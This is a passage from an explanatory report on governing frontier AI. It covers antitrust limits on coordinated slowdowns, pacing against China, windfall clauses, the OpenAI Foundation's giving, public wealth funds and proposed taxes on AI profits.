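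The first lawsuit came nine days later. On 21 September, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a claim that the four companies had coordinated a slowdown at the expense of paying subscribers. The subscribers need to show that the companies agreed on something. Praising the same essay on the same day isn't an agreement, though the subscribers' lawyers can use it as evidence of one. OpenAI and Anthropic could also point out that they each slowed different things at different times. This is a good legal defense, but it also suggests that their slowdowns were poorly coordinated.

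### Clearance, exemption or a ruse?

To reduce the legal risk, the Justice Department and the FTC could publish guidance on when they would judge a pause by the rule of reason. They have already opened an inquiry into how rivals may collaborate. Companies can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it intends to sue. A favorable answer is reassuring, but it doesn't stop a state or a customer from suing.

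Only Congress can grant a full exemption from antitrust law. It would have to decide which companies may cooperate, on what, for how long and under whose supervision. In one precedent, the federal government used an existing law during the Covid pandemic to let competing suppliers of medical goods plan together under official supervision. Congress could also impose the limit itself, so that companies wouldn't need an agreement that could be treated as a conspiracy. Felstead calls a limit set by Congress the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term.

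AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, had already doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both more regulation and an exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). But a company that sincerely wanted everyone to slow down could well ask for both regulation and an exemption, since it wouldn't know which it could get.

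Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". They propose carefully structured safety talks between the companies instead, until "real leadership arrives in Washington". There are good reasons for their suspicion. Companies can already share safety findings, lobby together for a law and slow down individually. A broad exemption would mainly add permission to limit output together, which is how cartels make money. Suppose four developers each spend $20 billion a year on their next models, and all agree to halve that spending. Each saves $10 billion a year and loses no customers to the others. The agreement might make the world safer, but the companies would have a financial reason to make it even if it didn't.

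"Ruse" still seems too strong, at least for Anthropic, which has delayed a model without any antitrust exemption. The better conclusion is that Congress shouldn't grant a broad exemption. A narrow one could cover only dangerous capabilities, expire after a year or two, put a public agency in charge, and require the companies to spend what they save on safety. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests. If he is right, the companies can start most of that work now.

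### Sacks's dare

On the evening of the September endorsements, David Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick, as Berkowitz reported.

Amodei denies the charge of regulatory capture, saying that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage (Fortune, 2026). The revenue thresholds in the state laws Anthropic backed support his claim, but a joint slowdown could still protect the leading companies from competition with each other.

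Sacks is right that any company may slow down alone, and a company can't use competition law as an excuse for refusing. Häggström also demands that companies slow down alone, but for nearly the opposite reason. Sacks worries that a slowdown would help America's adversaries, whereas Häggström thinks anyone on course to destroy the world must take every chance to delay doing so, whatever their competitors do.

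The usual objection, that a company that stops alone hands the lead to someone less careful, is a much better argument against quitting than against slowing a little. A company that slows down first, for six weeks, gives its rivals evidence that it means what it says. That evidence matters because, in the race example, being careful made sense for each developer only if it was fairly confident that the other would be careful too. Anthropic's delay partly answers the dare. The company would answer it more fully by trying the 60-day wait once to find out how much ground it loses.

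### Who should set the pace?

Karpf accepts that Amodei is genuinely worried, but observes that he wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Karpf also expects the industry to capture outside monitors that lack government authority, as Enron captured its auditor.

His objection applies especially to pacing. Whoever chooses the speed also chooses how long sick people wait for new drugs and how quickly workers have to find new jobs. Four chief executives should not decide that in a private meeting. Amodei partly agrees, since his second step involves democratic governments and he asks Congress for a law in his November essay. But until Congress acts, the companies will set the pace anyway, and a temporary agreement that a public agency could inspect and cancel would be better than leaving them to race.

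### The American lead as a budget

Amodei worries most about the objection that Chinese developers would catch up. He writes that pacing within democracies "will be limited by the lead" their companies have over authoritarian states, above all China. If American companies slow down by more than this lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will pull ahead.

He estimates that the lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. If it is nine months, and American companies drop to half speed while Chinese companies carry on as before, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and disappears after 18 months. By then the Americans have done nine months' worth of work in 18, so they have gained nine months for safety, the same length as their original lead. A sharper slowdown would use up the lead sooner and a milder one later, but neither would gain them more than nine months.

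Amodei hopes his plan will provide an extra year or two, but a lead of six to twelve months would allow a delay of one year at most, and only by giving up the whole lead. He therefore wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to China, which could lengthen the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that America has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

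The budget may also be larger than the simple sum. Chinese developers learn from American models and research, so they might slow down somewhat if the Americans did. But several of them publish their weights, so if a slowdown let them take the lead, anyone might be able to download and alter the world's best models. This argument also doesn't justify a race between OpenAI and Anthropic that uses up the lead by accident, for example by letting someone steal a model's weights. Better security is one precaution that makes the lead safer, even if it uses up six weeks of it.

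The surest way to get more time is for China to slow down too. In September, Berkowitz saw no sign that anyone there was having similar second thoughts. Amodei described several possible agreements, from easier to harder. Governments could ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. They could agree to test models before release, perhaps through an international standards body. The hardest agreement would limit how fast AI improves itself. He thinks each side would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compares such a limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles while leaving each side able to deter the other.

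The White House made a little progress in September when it took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomed. But an agreement to limit the pace of AI development would be far harder to verify than a missile treaty, because satellites could count missile silos and can find a large data center, but they can't show whether a company is using its chips to answer customers' questions or to train the next model.

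## Company promises to give away AI profits

An agreement to slow down, even one that included China, would leave the profits from AI with the companies' owners. The owners could promise part of that money to everyone else through a windfall clause, which commits a company in advance to give away a rising share of its profits if they become extremely large. This promise is easiest to make while nobody knows how large the profits will be.

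### What a company would owe

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), which received some funding from OpenAI, works out the idea in detail. It treats a company's yearly profits as a windfall once they reach about 1 percent of world economic output. The threshold is a share of output because AI might make the whole economy much bigger. A profit of $1 trillion would be astonishing today but fairly ordinary if the world became 20 times as rich.

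The clause works like an income tax, so each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket. Suppose the world produces $100 trillion a year, slightly less than it really does, and one company earns 2 percent of that, or $2 trillion before tax. Under the brackets that O'Keefe and colleagues use as an illustration, it would owe this much:

| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Company's profit in this bracket | Amount owed |
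|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $100 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $900 billion | $9 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1,000 billion | $200 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

The total is $209 billion, or about 10.5 percent of the company's profit.

O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached the 20 percent bracket. When they wrote, only the oil company Saudi Aramco had reached even the 1 percent bracket. OpenAI and Anthropic each bring in roughly $50 billion a year, so they would owe nothing today even if all of that revenue were profit. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made about $120 billion before tax in 2024, when world output was around $111 trillion. It would have owed about $90 million, less than a tenth of a percent of its profit.

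So the clause would pay out almost nothing in most possible futures. For example, if AI put millions of people out of work while competition kept each developer's profits below $100 billion, those people would get no money from the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this because they designed the clause for a narrow set of unlikely outcomes and expect other policies to deal with the rest.

### Why sign before getting rich

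Promising to give away unlikely profits costs a company little. In one example from the report, a company has a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onward, in a world economy of $268 trillion. If it did, it would owe $488 billion every year. O'Keefe and colleagues discount that money by 10 percent a year, since money due later costs less than money due now, and allow for the 99 percent chance that the company owes nothing. They put the cost of signing in 2019 at about $650 million.

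They note that this is about 60 percent more than the drug company Gilead, the most generous corporate donor of 2015, gave away that year. The comparison makes the clause look more expensive than it is, because it sets the cost of the promise for all time, $650 million, against a single year of Gilead's giving.

The cost of the promise rises quickly as the windfall gets closer and more likely. If the windfall were 10 years away instead of 41, and its chance were 10 percent instead of 1 percent, the same promise would cost about $170 billion, or 260 times as much. O'Keefe and colleagues called their project time-sensitive for this reason, and many people at the leading companies now expect transformative AI much sooner than 2060.

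In return, a company that signs might attract better staff and keep more customers. The report cites a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 percent lower wages than firms with a poor one. A discount that large seems implausible for AI researchers, some of whom Meta was offering $100 million. Protection from governments may be worth more. If one company earns trillions while unemployment soars, politicians will want to tax it heavily or seize it. A company that has already promised to share its profits, including with people abroad, can argue that this would take money their own citizens were about to receive.

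Signing early also makes the promise easier to defend if shareholders challenge it. Delaware courts let directors give away company money if the gift is reasonable, and as a rough guide they have used the tax code's limit on deductions for corporate gifts, which is 10 percent of taxable income. A payment of $209 billion would slightly exceed that limit. But O'Keefe and colleagues argue that courts should judge the decision by its expected cost when the directors made it, as courts do with stock options. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005 that later earned him more than $5.3 billion, although the company had been valued at $100 million earlier that year. The options were reasonable when Facebook granted them because nobody knew the company would become so valuable.

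By the same reasoning, if an ordinary corporation waits until a windfall is in sight, its directors may no longer be able to sign such a promise without breaching their duty to shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic would probably have more freedom to sign.

### Would a court enforce it?

O'Keefe and colleagues think the clause would bind a company under American law. It would be an ordinary contract if the organization receiving the money promised something in return, such as setting up programs to spend it. Even without such a promise, courts tend to enforce promises to charities. Some states, including California and New York, enforce them only if someone acted because of the promise, but creating an organization to distribute the money should meet that requirement.

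A shareholder might still sue to stop the first enormous payment. According to the report, Delaware judges would probably refuse to block it, because they very rarely take away an innocent third party's contractual rights. This is an informed guess, since no court has ruled on a contract like this one.

*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's essay about English law, is much less optimistic. English courts usually order a company that breaks a contract to pay for the loss. If the company breaks the clause before the windfall arrives, perhaps by selling its best technology, a judge has to estimate profits that don't exist yet, and may dismiss them as "remote speculation" and award very little.

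The company therefore has a strong incentive to break the contract. Suppose it owes $209 billion, and fighting the case would cost $1 billion in legal fees. If losing only means paying what it owed anyway, it saves money on average by refusing to pay unless its chance of losing is above 99.5 percent. It would also lose customers and staff, but a company earning $2 trillion a year may not depend on their goodwill.

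The essay suggests letting a panel of experts set the damages, or promising shares instead of cash. English courts are more willing to order a company to hand over a special class of shares, because nobody can buy a substitute elsewhere. Its author doesn't consider any of these fixes foolproof.

### Moving the money, and deciding who spends it

A company could also try to arrange its accounts so that it never owes anything. O'Keefe and colleagues have decent answers to the obvious ways to do this. If the company assigns the profits to a subsidiary, the contract can cover the whole corporate group. If it rushes to pay the money out as dividends, it breaks the law, because it has to account for its debts first. If it sells its AI to a company that hasn't signed, the sale price counts as profit, and the seller owes a share of it under the clause.

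The answer about sales works less well if the sale happens early. Suppose a developer sells a promising system for $50 billion, years before anyone realizes that it will earn trillions. If the developer had no other profits, it would owe nothing, because $50 billion falls in the zero-rate bracket. The buyer would owe nothing either, because it never signed.

The clause could also deter investors. If two developers are otherwise equal, an investor will prefer the one that keeps all its profits, so the clause might help a less generous company win. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying the charity in shares that rank behind those of new investors. They also say the clause may not be worth pursuing if it can't avoid harmful incentives.

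The report doesn't fully solve the problem of enforcing the clause. By the time the clause matters, the company that signed it will be one of the most powerful organizations in the world, able to hire the best lawyers, find loopholes or bribe officials. The report suggests choosing a court with broad jurisdiction, making the company pay the other side's legal fees, and giving the charity access to any AI that would help the company in court. These measures would help, but they wouldn't work against a company that could ignore judges.

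Someone also has to decide how to spend the money. At $209 billion a year, it would roughly equal all the foreign aid from rich countries, so the few trustees controlling it would have more influence over poor countries than most governments do. O'Keefe and colleagues want the spending to be effective, accountable and legitimate, and suggest electing some of the decision-makers or giving international organizations a say. They also suggest letting the companies influence the spending to make them willing to sign, though any influence a company keeps makes its gift less complete.

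No AI company is known to have signed a windfall clause.

### OpenAI's old cap on profits

OpenAI had a similar arrangement until 2025. Its first outside investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return no more than $1 billion. Later investors had lower limits, and anything above the limits would go to OpenAI's nonprofit. When OpenAI restructured, it replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares that have no limit, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received its 26 percent stake.

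Whether the public lost from this change depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose investors had put in $10 billion, with their returns capped at 100 times their investment. They would have taken the first $1 trillion of gains, and the nonprofit would have received the rest. At total gains of $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the cap, while a 26 percent stake would give it $260 billion. The two arrangements would give it the same amount at about $1.35 trillion. At $10 trillion, it would have received $9 trillion under the cap, compared with $2.6 trillion from the stake.

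So the change probably helped the public if OpenAI's profits turn out to be modest, and hurt it if they are extreme, which is the case the cap was meant for. The Foundation also holds rights to more shares, which could reduce that loss. And the Foundation already has its stake, whereas under the cap the nonprofit would have had to collect trillions of dollars from OpenAI's investors when they had the most to gain by changing the rules.

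### What the OpenAI Foundation has given

The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with about $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing. Of that, $140.2 billion was shares in OpenAI and $26.8 billion was rights to further shares. The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations during the year.

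That is about 25 cents for every $1,000 it owned. American law generally requires private foundations, such as the Gates Foundation, to pay out about 5 percent of their investments each year, or $50 for every $1,000. At that rate, the OpenAI Foundation would have to pay out about $8.4 billion a year. But the rule does not appear to apply to it, because the foundation "is not private", according to the report quoted by Slashdot. Harvard University, also a public charity, doesn't have to follow the rule either.

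The comparison for 2025 is a little unfair. The Foundation got its stake only in late October, and even a private foundation has until the end of the following year to meet the requirement. The figures for 2026 are a better test:

- The Foundation has committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", meaning work to reduce AI's risks. When the Associated Press (2025) reported on the commitment, OpenAI had not said how quickly it would pay the money out.
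- In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, some of it counting towards the $25 billion.
- By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a brief Chinese account based on another outlet's report.

This is a huge increase, and the Foundation seems to be ahead of its own schedule. But $1 billion is only 0.6 percent of what it owned at the start of the year, and its stake has almost certainly become more valuable since. At $1 billion a year, it would take 25 years to give away the $25 billion, compared with three years if it gave away 5 percent of its assets annually.

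The OpenAI Foundation has legitimate reasons to start slowly. A charity that tries to give away $8 billion with a handful of employees will waste a lot of it. In *Come build the OpenAI Foundation*, the Foundation called its team "still small" and advertised more than 20 jobs, including one running its grantmaking system. Its wealth is also in shares of a private company, so it has to find buyers before it can spend much. Finding them shouldn't be very hard if investors will pay what OpenAI has been asking for new shares.

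The Foundation could also argue that waiting will let it give more. If its shares grow by 20 percent a year, $1 billion becomes about $2.5 billion in five years. This argument is fair for a charity that builds libraries but much weaker for one that wants to prepare the world for dangerous AI, because the preparation is worth most before the danger arrives. Keeping $167 billion in a single company is also risky.

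The early grants were also less global than OpenAI's promise to benefit "all of humanity". The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports that $40.5 million of the 2025 money went to 208 community groups, all in the United States. A further $9.5 million followed, and the Foundation promised the fund another $50 million for 2026.

### Founders who promise their own money

Anthropic has no equivalent of the OpenAI Foundation and relies on pledges from its founders and employees. The founders own roughly 10 percent of the company and have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, so their pledge covers about 8 percent of the company. At the mid-2026 valuation of $965 billion, that share was worth about $77 billion.

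Milton Friedman's objection to corporate giving hardly applies to the founders' pledges, because the founders are giving away their own money. Anthropic's matching of staff donations is closer to a corporate promise, since all the shareholders bear the cost. But neither covers the profits that go to outside investors, who own much of the company and have promised nothing. The company's shares now trade publicly, which will make it easier for the founders to sell some and start giving, and for outsiders to notice if they don't.

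When Google prepared to sell shares in 2004, it said it would contribute about 1 percent of its equity and profits to its foundation, along with some of its employees' time. O'Keefe and colleagues say it followed through the next year. The promise had nothing to do with AI, and the percentage doesn't rise as Google gets richer.

Meta and xAI aren't known to have promised any share of their profits, but the people who control them have made personal pledges. In 2015 Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, said they would give away 99 percent of their Facebook shares during their lives, through an organization they control. Musk has signed the Giving Pledge, a nonbinding promise by billionaires to donate more than half of their wealth.

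| Promise | Part of the company's gains it covers | When the money is due | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Nothing at first, about 10.5% at 2% of world output | Each year that profits are high enough | The organization named in the contract |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | 26%, plus rights to more shares | No fixed schedule | Two attorneys general |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | About 8% | No public schedule | Probably nobody |
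| Zuckerberg and Chan's pledge | Roughly 13% | During their lives | Probably nobody |
| Google's 2004 pledge | About 1% | From 2005 | Probably nobody |

Meta does surprisingly well here because Zuckerberg owns roughly 13 percent of the company and promised to give away nearly all of his stake. But he made that promise long before the AI boom, and his organization can invest in businesses as well as give to charity.

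### Sharing the product instead of the profit

Access has reached far more people than any of this money. By August 2026 a billion people were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), and most of them pay nothing. If ChatGPT is worth $10 a month to the average user, users gain $120 billion a year, which is 120 times what the Foundation planned to invest in its first year of large-scale giving. The $10 is a guess, but even at $1 a month users would gain $12 billion a year. This fits Nordhaus's finding that most of the value of an innovation goes to its users.

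Free access is still a poor substitute for a share of the profits. OpenAI can add advertisements, lower the limits on free use or keep its best models for paying customers, and free users have no say in these decisions. Free access also does little for people who lose work to AI.

Free access also does the least for the poorest people. *Democratising AI*, a 2023 paper on what it would mean to share AI more widely, lists avoiding a wider gap between leading and lagging countries as one aim of distributing profits. Free chatbots could widen that gap, because roughly two billion people have no internet connection and many others can't use a chatbot in their own language.

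Some companies have made special offers in poorer countries. In late 2025 OpenAI gave Indian users a free year of ChatGPT Go, one of its cheaper paid plans, and Google offered 18 months of a paid Gemini plan to customers of the Indian phone company Jio. These offers are useful, but they are also what a company would do to win customers in a huge market, and no company is competing this hard for users in Chad, a much smaller market.

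A more promising approach is to build something that poor people can use without buying anything. In 2025 the Indian government used a Google AI model to help forecast when the monsoon would arrive, and sent the forecasts to about 38 million farmers. A farmer who plants too early can lose the seed, so a text message with a good forecast may help her more than a chatbot. The OpenAI Foundation has also announced work on AI forecasting for small farmers.

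### Giving away the weights

Developers can share more of AI's benefits by publishing a model's weights. A hospital in Nairobi can then run the model on its own computers without sending patients' records to California. It can adapt the model to Swahili and keep using it if the developer raises its prices or goes bankrupt. Other firms can sell access to the same model, which pushes prices down and leaves less of a windfall to share.

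The largest models need expensive hardware, so most people would still use them through a company. But they could choose among several companies, and none of them could take the model away.

The developer couldn't either, even if someone trained the model further until it stopped refusing harmful requests. Suppose publishing a model would bring the world $50 billion in extra benefits but raise the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The benefits outweigh the expected harm only if the chance rises by less than half a percentage point, and nobody can estimate such chances that precisely.

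Publishing weights is probably the best way to share a model that can't do anything very dangerous, and a bad way to share one that can. A delay could help with some of the models in between. If a model is good at finding security flaws, its developer can keep the weights private for a year while software companies use the model to fix their products, then publish them. This works much less well for biological weapons, because people can't fix their immune systems the way companies fix software. Before publishing a model that could help make such a weapon, a developer would need evidence of better defenses, such as faster vaccines or reliable checks on who can order synthetic DNA.

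## Public ownership and taxation of AI profits

A developer that gives something away decides how much to give and can usually stop. If the public owned part of the company, or if Congress taxed it more heavily, people outside the company would make those decisions. In 2026 OpenAI, President Trump and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders all supported some kind of public ownership, though in very different amounts.

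### Alaska's example

A public wealth fund is a state-run fund that holds company shares and uses the returns for citizens. The best-known American example is the Alaska Permanent Fund, in which the state constitution has required Alaska to save at least a quarter of its oil royalties since 1976. A state-owned corporation invests the money in shares, bonds and property around the world, and its managers vote the shares. Each year the legislature may spend about 5 percent of the fund's value. It pays some of that to residents in equal amounts and uses the rest for public services.

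Even when a public fund is very rich, the payments people receive depend on how much money politicians leave for them. According to Sanders's summary of his *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the Alaska Permanent Fund holds more than $89 billion and paid every Alaskan $1,000 in 2025. That was less than 1 percent of the roughly $120,000 the fund holds per resident. The 2022 payment was more than $3,000.

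Alaska had one big advantage because the state already owned the oil. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raises this point against Sanders's plan, according to Leddy in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. An AI fund would have to get its shares from their current owners. Sanders thinks the public has a claim to them anyway, because the models were trained on the public's books, songs and photographs.

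Alaska also spreads its money across thousands of companies, whereas a fund that held only AI shares could lose most of its value in one bad year.

### Who wants what

OpenAI proposed a national fund in an April 2026 policy paper. The paper recommended investing in "diversified, long-term assets" but did not specify where the money would come from, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. Altman had been more specific in 2021, when he suggested taxing large companies 2.5 percent of their market value every year, payable in shares. After ten years, the public would own about 22 percent of each company.

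OpenAI's later offer was much smaller. In July the Financial Times reported that the company had discussed donating 5 percent of its shares to the government, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI reportedly proposes handing US government 5 percent stake* (2026). OpenAI wanted other labs to donate similar stakes, but Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign that they would, Tom's Hardware reported. The talks were "very preliminary", according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). Neither side had announced a deal by early December.

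Trump said in June that he would meet AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public", which he said would become "very rich" (Zuckerman, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*). He had ordered plans for a national wealth fund in February 2025, but DeHaven points out that an executive order can't create one. The government has instead taken stakes in individual companies. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) reports that by July the government's 10 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel was worth about five times what it had paid. The government also has stakes in steel, mining and quantum computing companies, but it has not announced one in a frontier AI developer. Semafor's reporter thought one would probably never materialize.

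Sanders introduced his bill on 18 June. Every company with at least $200 million a year in AI sales would pay a one-time tax of half its shares. A seven-member commission, including an expert in AI safety and a representative of labor, would vote the shares. The president would nominate the members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Companies such as Google would have 90 days to separate their AI business from their other businesses, although large companies often take a year or more to split off a division.

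The threshold is also badly designed. A startup with $199 million in AI sales would keep all its shares, but at $200 million it would lose half. Critics quoted by Columbia Gorge News expect AI companies to move abroad. The bill has rules against companies moving their headquarters only on paper, but these wouldn't stop founders from starting new companies in London. Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. It had not passed by early December, and it will lapse when that Congress ends in January.

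Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) proposes extending to all working-age adults the individual investment accounts that the government now opens for newborns. Policymakers could put shares in AI companies into these accounts. Anthropic mentions national wealth funds only as something that might become necessary if unemployment passed its historical peaks, and says it isn't ready to advocate specific policies for that case. Sanders's summary overstates the company's position by saying it proposed such funds.

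In July, both Anthropic and the Trump administration denied discussing a government stake in the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake*. Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November, so a government could now buy some without the company's agreement.

| | Where the shares would come from | Who would vote them | Who would benefit | Position in early December 2026 |
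|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Donations, reportedly 5% | Not settled | American citizens | No deal announced |
| Trump | Not settled | Not settled | The American public | No stake in a frontier developer announced |
| Sanders | A one-time tax of 50% | A seven-member commission | Americans, through payments and services | Not passed |
| Anthropic | Not settled, but could include AI companies' shares | Not settled | Americans with accounts | A proposal, with no offer of its own shares |

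### Eight dollars a year

OpenAI was seeking new money in October at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round*. Five percent of that is $70 billion. Shared among 340 million Americans, it comes to

$70 billion ÷ 340 million ≈ $206

If the fund paid out 4 percent a year, each person would get about $8. In November OpenAI settled for a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*), which would lower the payment to about $7.

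| What the public owns | Value per American | Yearly payment at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of a company worth $1.25 trillion | $184 | $7 |
| 5% of a company worth $1.4 trillion | $206 | $8 |
| 50% of a company worth $1.4 trillion | $2,059 | $82 |
| 50% of companies worth $14 trillion | $20,588 | $824 |
| 5% of a company worth $170 trillion | $25,000 | $1,000 |

For a 5 percent stake in OpenAI to pay everyone $1,000 a year, the company would have to be worth $170 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. If its value grew by 20 percent a year from $1.4 trillion, it would take about 26 years to reach that level.

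A larger stake in more companies would make a difference much sooner. Sanders's office estimates that his fund would be worth $7 trillion, which implies companies worth $14 trillion. That is several times the value of OpenAI and Anthropic together, but his bill also covers data centers, computing infrastructure and robotics. He would pay out 5 percent a year, or about $1,030 per person. He also wants this money to help pay for health care, education and housing, but paying everyone $1,000 would leave almost nothing for those.

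Sanders's fund would need cash to make payments, but fast-growing companies rarely pay dividends. Rinehart, interviewed by Semafor, expects AI companies to pay none "in any normal sense for a very long time". The fund might therefore have to sell about $350 billion of shares every year, more than four times what Anthropic raised in its record-breaking listing. It would also lose votes with each sale. If it sold 5 percent of its holding every year, the public's half of each company would shrink to about a quarter in 14 years.

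A small fund could still do a lot for a small group. Divided among all Americans, $2.8 billion a year is about $8 each, but it would give 100,000 displaced workers $28,000 each. The fund would also work a little like insurance, since AI shares would probably be worth most if AI took over a great deal of paid work.

### When the government owns what it regulates

The main objection to public ownership is that a government with shares in OpenAI would lose money by restraining it. If regulators imposed a delay that cut OpenAI's value by 10 percent from $1.25 trillion, the government would lose $6.25 billion on a 5 percent stake and $62.5 billion on a 50 percent stake.

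The federal government already receives a share of AI companies' profits through the corporate tax. If OpenAI earned $100 billion before tax, the 21 percent tax would bring in $21 billion. A 5 percent stake in the company would add a claim to less than $4 billion of the remaining $79 billion. So a small stake wouldn't greatly change how much the government wants the industry to succeed.

Owning part of an AI company could change how the government treats that company compared with its competitors. If the US government owned part of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, it would gain financially from blocking a Claude model and letting a similar GPT model through. DeHaven doubts that an owner can be a neutral regulator, since the government also buys from these companies, investigates them and can prosecute them.

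The Intel deal gives some support to this worry. Fortune (2026) reported that when the government took its shares, it dropped its rights to claw back an earlier $2.2 billion grant and to share in the profits. It therefore gave up some control even as it became a shareholder. Accounts in Trump's name later bought Intel shares. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says his children manage his assets. Still, a president who owns the same stock as the government has one more reason to protect the share price.

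OpenAI also had reasons to want the government as a friendly shareholder. Its offer became public days after Washington delayed one of its models, according to Tom's Hardware. Zuckerman suspects that AI companies may be looking for insurance against regulation, and The Next Web interprets the 5 percent offer as a hedge against Sanders's proposed 50 percent. That hedge can't be the only motive, because Altman had been privately pitching a government stake well before Sanders announced his plan, as Fortune (2026) reported.

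Officials could also use their power over a company to pressure it into giving up shares. Semafor suggested in June that the export controls on two of Anthropic's models could lead to a public stake in the company. The Standard's *Trump administration and Anthropic have not discussed the government taking a stake* reports that the government lifted the controls within weeks, and there is no evidence that it asked for shares in return. But a company waiting for permission to sell its best product would find such a request hard to refuse.

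Supporters of public ownership think it would give people a say in what AI companies do. Wilkins and Tucker argue that the main question is whether the public has a say while a handful of companies remake work and public debate. They cite carmakers such as Volkswagen and Renault, where they say European governments' stakes have limited the loss of jobs to other countries.

The German state of Lower Saxony holds 20 percent of the votes at Volkswagen and has used its influence to protect local factories, but it didn't stop the company from rigging its diesel engines to cheat on pollution tests. American regulators, who owned no shares, exposed the cheating in 2015. A public shareholder may protect its own voters' jobs much better than other people's health, and many of AI's dangers would fall on people who aren't its voters.

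A 5 percent stake in OpenAI would give its holder very little say, since the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors. The half stake that Sanders proposes in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* would carry real power. He also calls for the government to have equal representation on company boards, which would be enough to block a reckless release.

The bill would also give seven presidential nominees enormous influence over every large AI company. It allows no more than four of them to come from one party and sets strict rules on conflicts of interest. Those limits would help, but a judge has already found that the government retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. A future president might prefer nominees who would use their influence in the boardroom to retaliate in the same way.

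Norway has a good way to avoid the conflict between owning companies and regulating them. Its oil fund invests only abroad, so Norwegian regulators seldom police companies that the fund owns. The United States can't easily copy this, because most of the leading AI companies are American. It could instead hold equal stakes in all of them, give up its shareholder votes and keep the fund's managers away from regulators. That would remove most of the temptation to play favorites, but the public would have no say as a shareholder. People who want the public to be able to stop a dangerous model would do better to ask for a law that lets officials block it, which wouldn't require the government to own shares.

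### Taxing profits, or taxing use

A tax could raise the money without anyone handing over stock. According to The Decoder, OpenAI suggested in an April paper higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings. Amodei has suggested paying for a universal basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax. Anthropic's framework also includes possible levies on AI companies' revenue, on computing power, or on tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Anthropic doesn't endorse any of these levies yet. It says it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share" but doesn't suggest a rate.

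An extra 5 percent tax on profits would work much like a 5 percent stake without votes, since the government would get five cents of each dollar of profit. It would apply equally to every developer, so officials would have less reason to favor one. But the next Congress could repeal it, and companies could try to book their profits in countries with lower taxes. It would also raise little while developers spend most of their income on chips, and American companies can use losses from those years to reduce later tax bills.

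A levy on revenue would bring in money immediately. Dina reported that OpenAI's revenue was nearing $70 billion. A 4 percent levy on that would raise about $2.8 billion, roughly what a 5 percent stake would pay out at the $1.4 trillion valuation. Customers would pay part of the levy through higher prices.

Taxing tokens is harder to defend. A hospital that used a million tokens to write clearer letters to patients would pay the same as a bank that used a million to replace its analysts. Any business that can run a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers might avoid the tax. A tax on computing power would be harder to avoid, though it would also fall on useful research.

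Some new tax may be necessary just to keep government revenue steady. Anthropic notes that the United States taxes work more heavily than capital. Suppose an employer spends $100,000 a year on a worker, including $25,000 that goes to the government in taxes. The employer then replaces the worker with AI that costs $20,000, from a developer that makes no profit, and pays 21 percent tax on the $80,000 it saves. The government now collects $16,800 instead of $25,000, just as the worker starts to need help.

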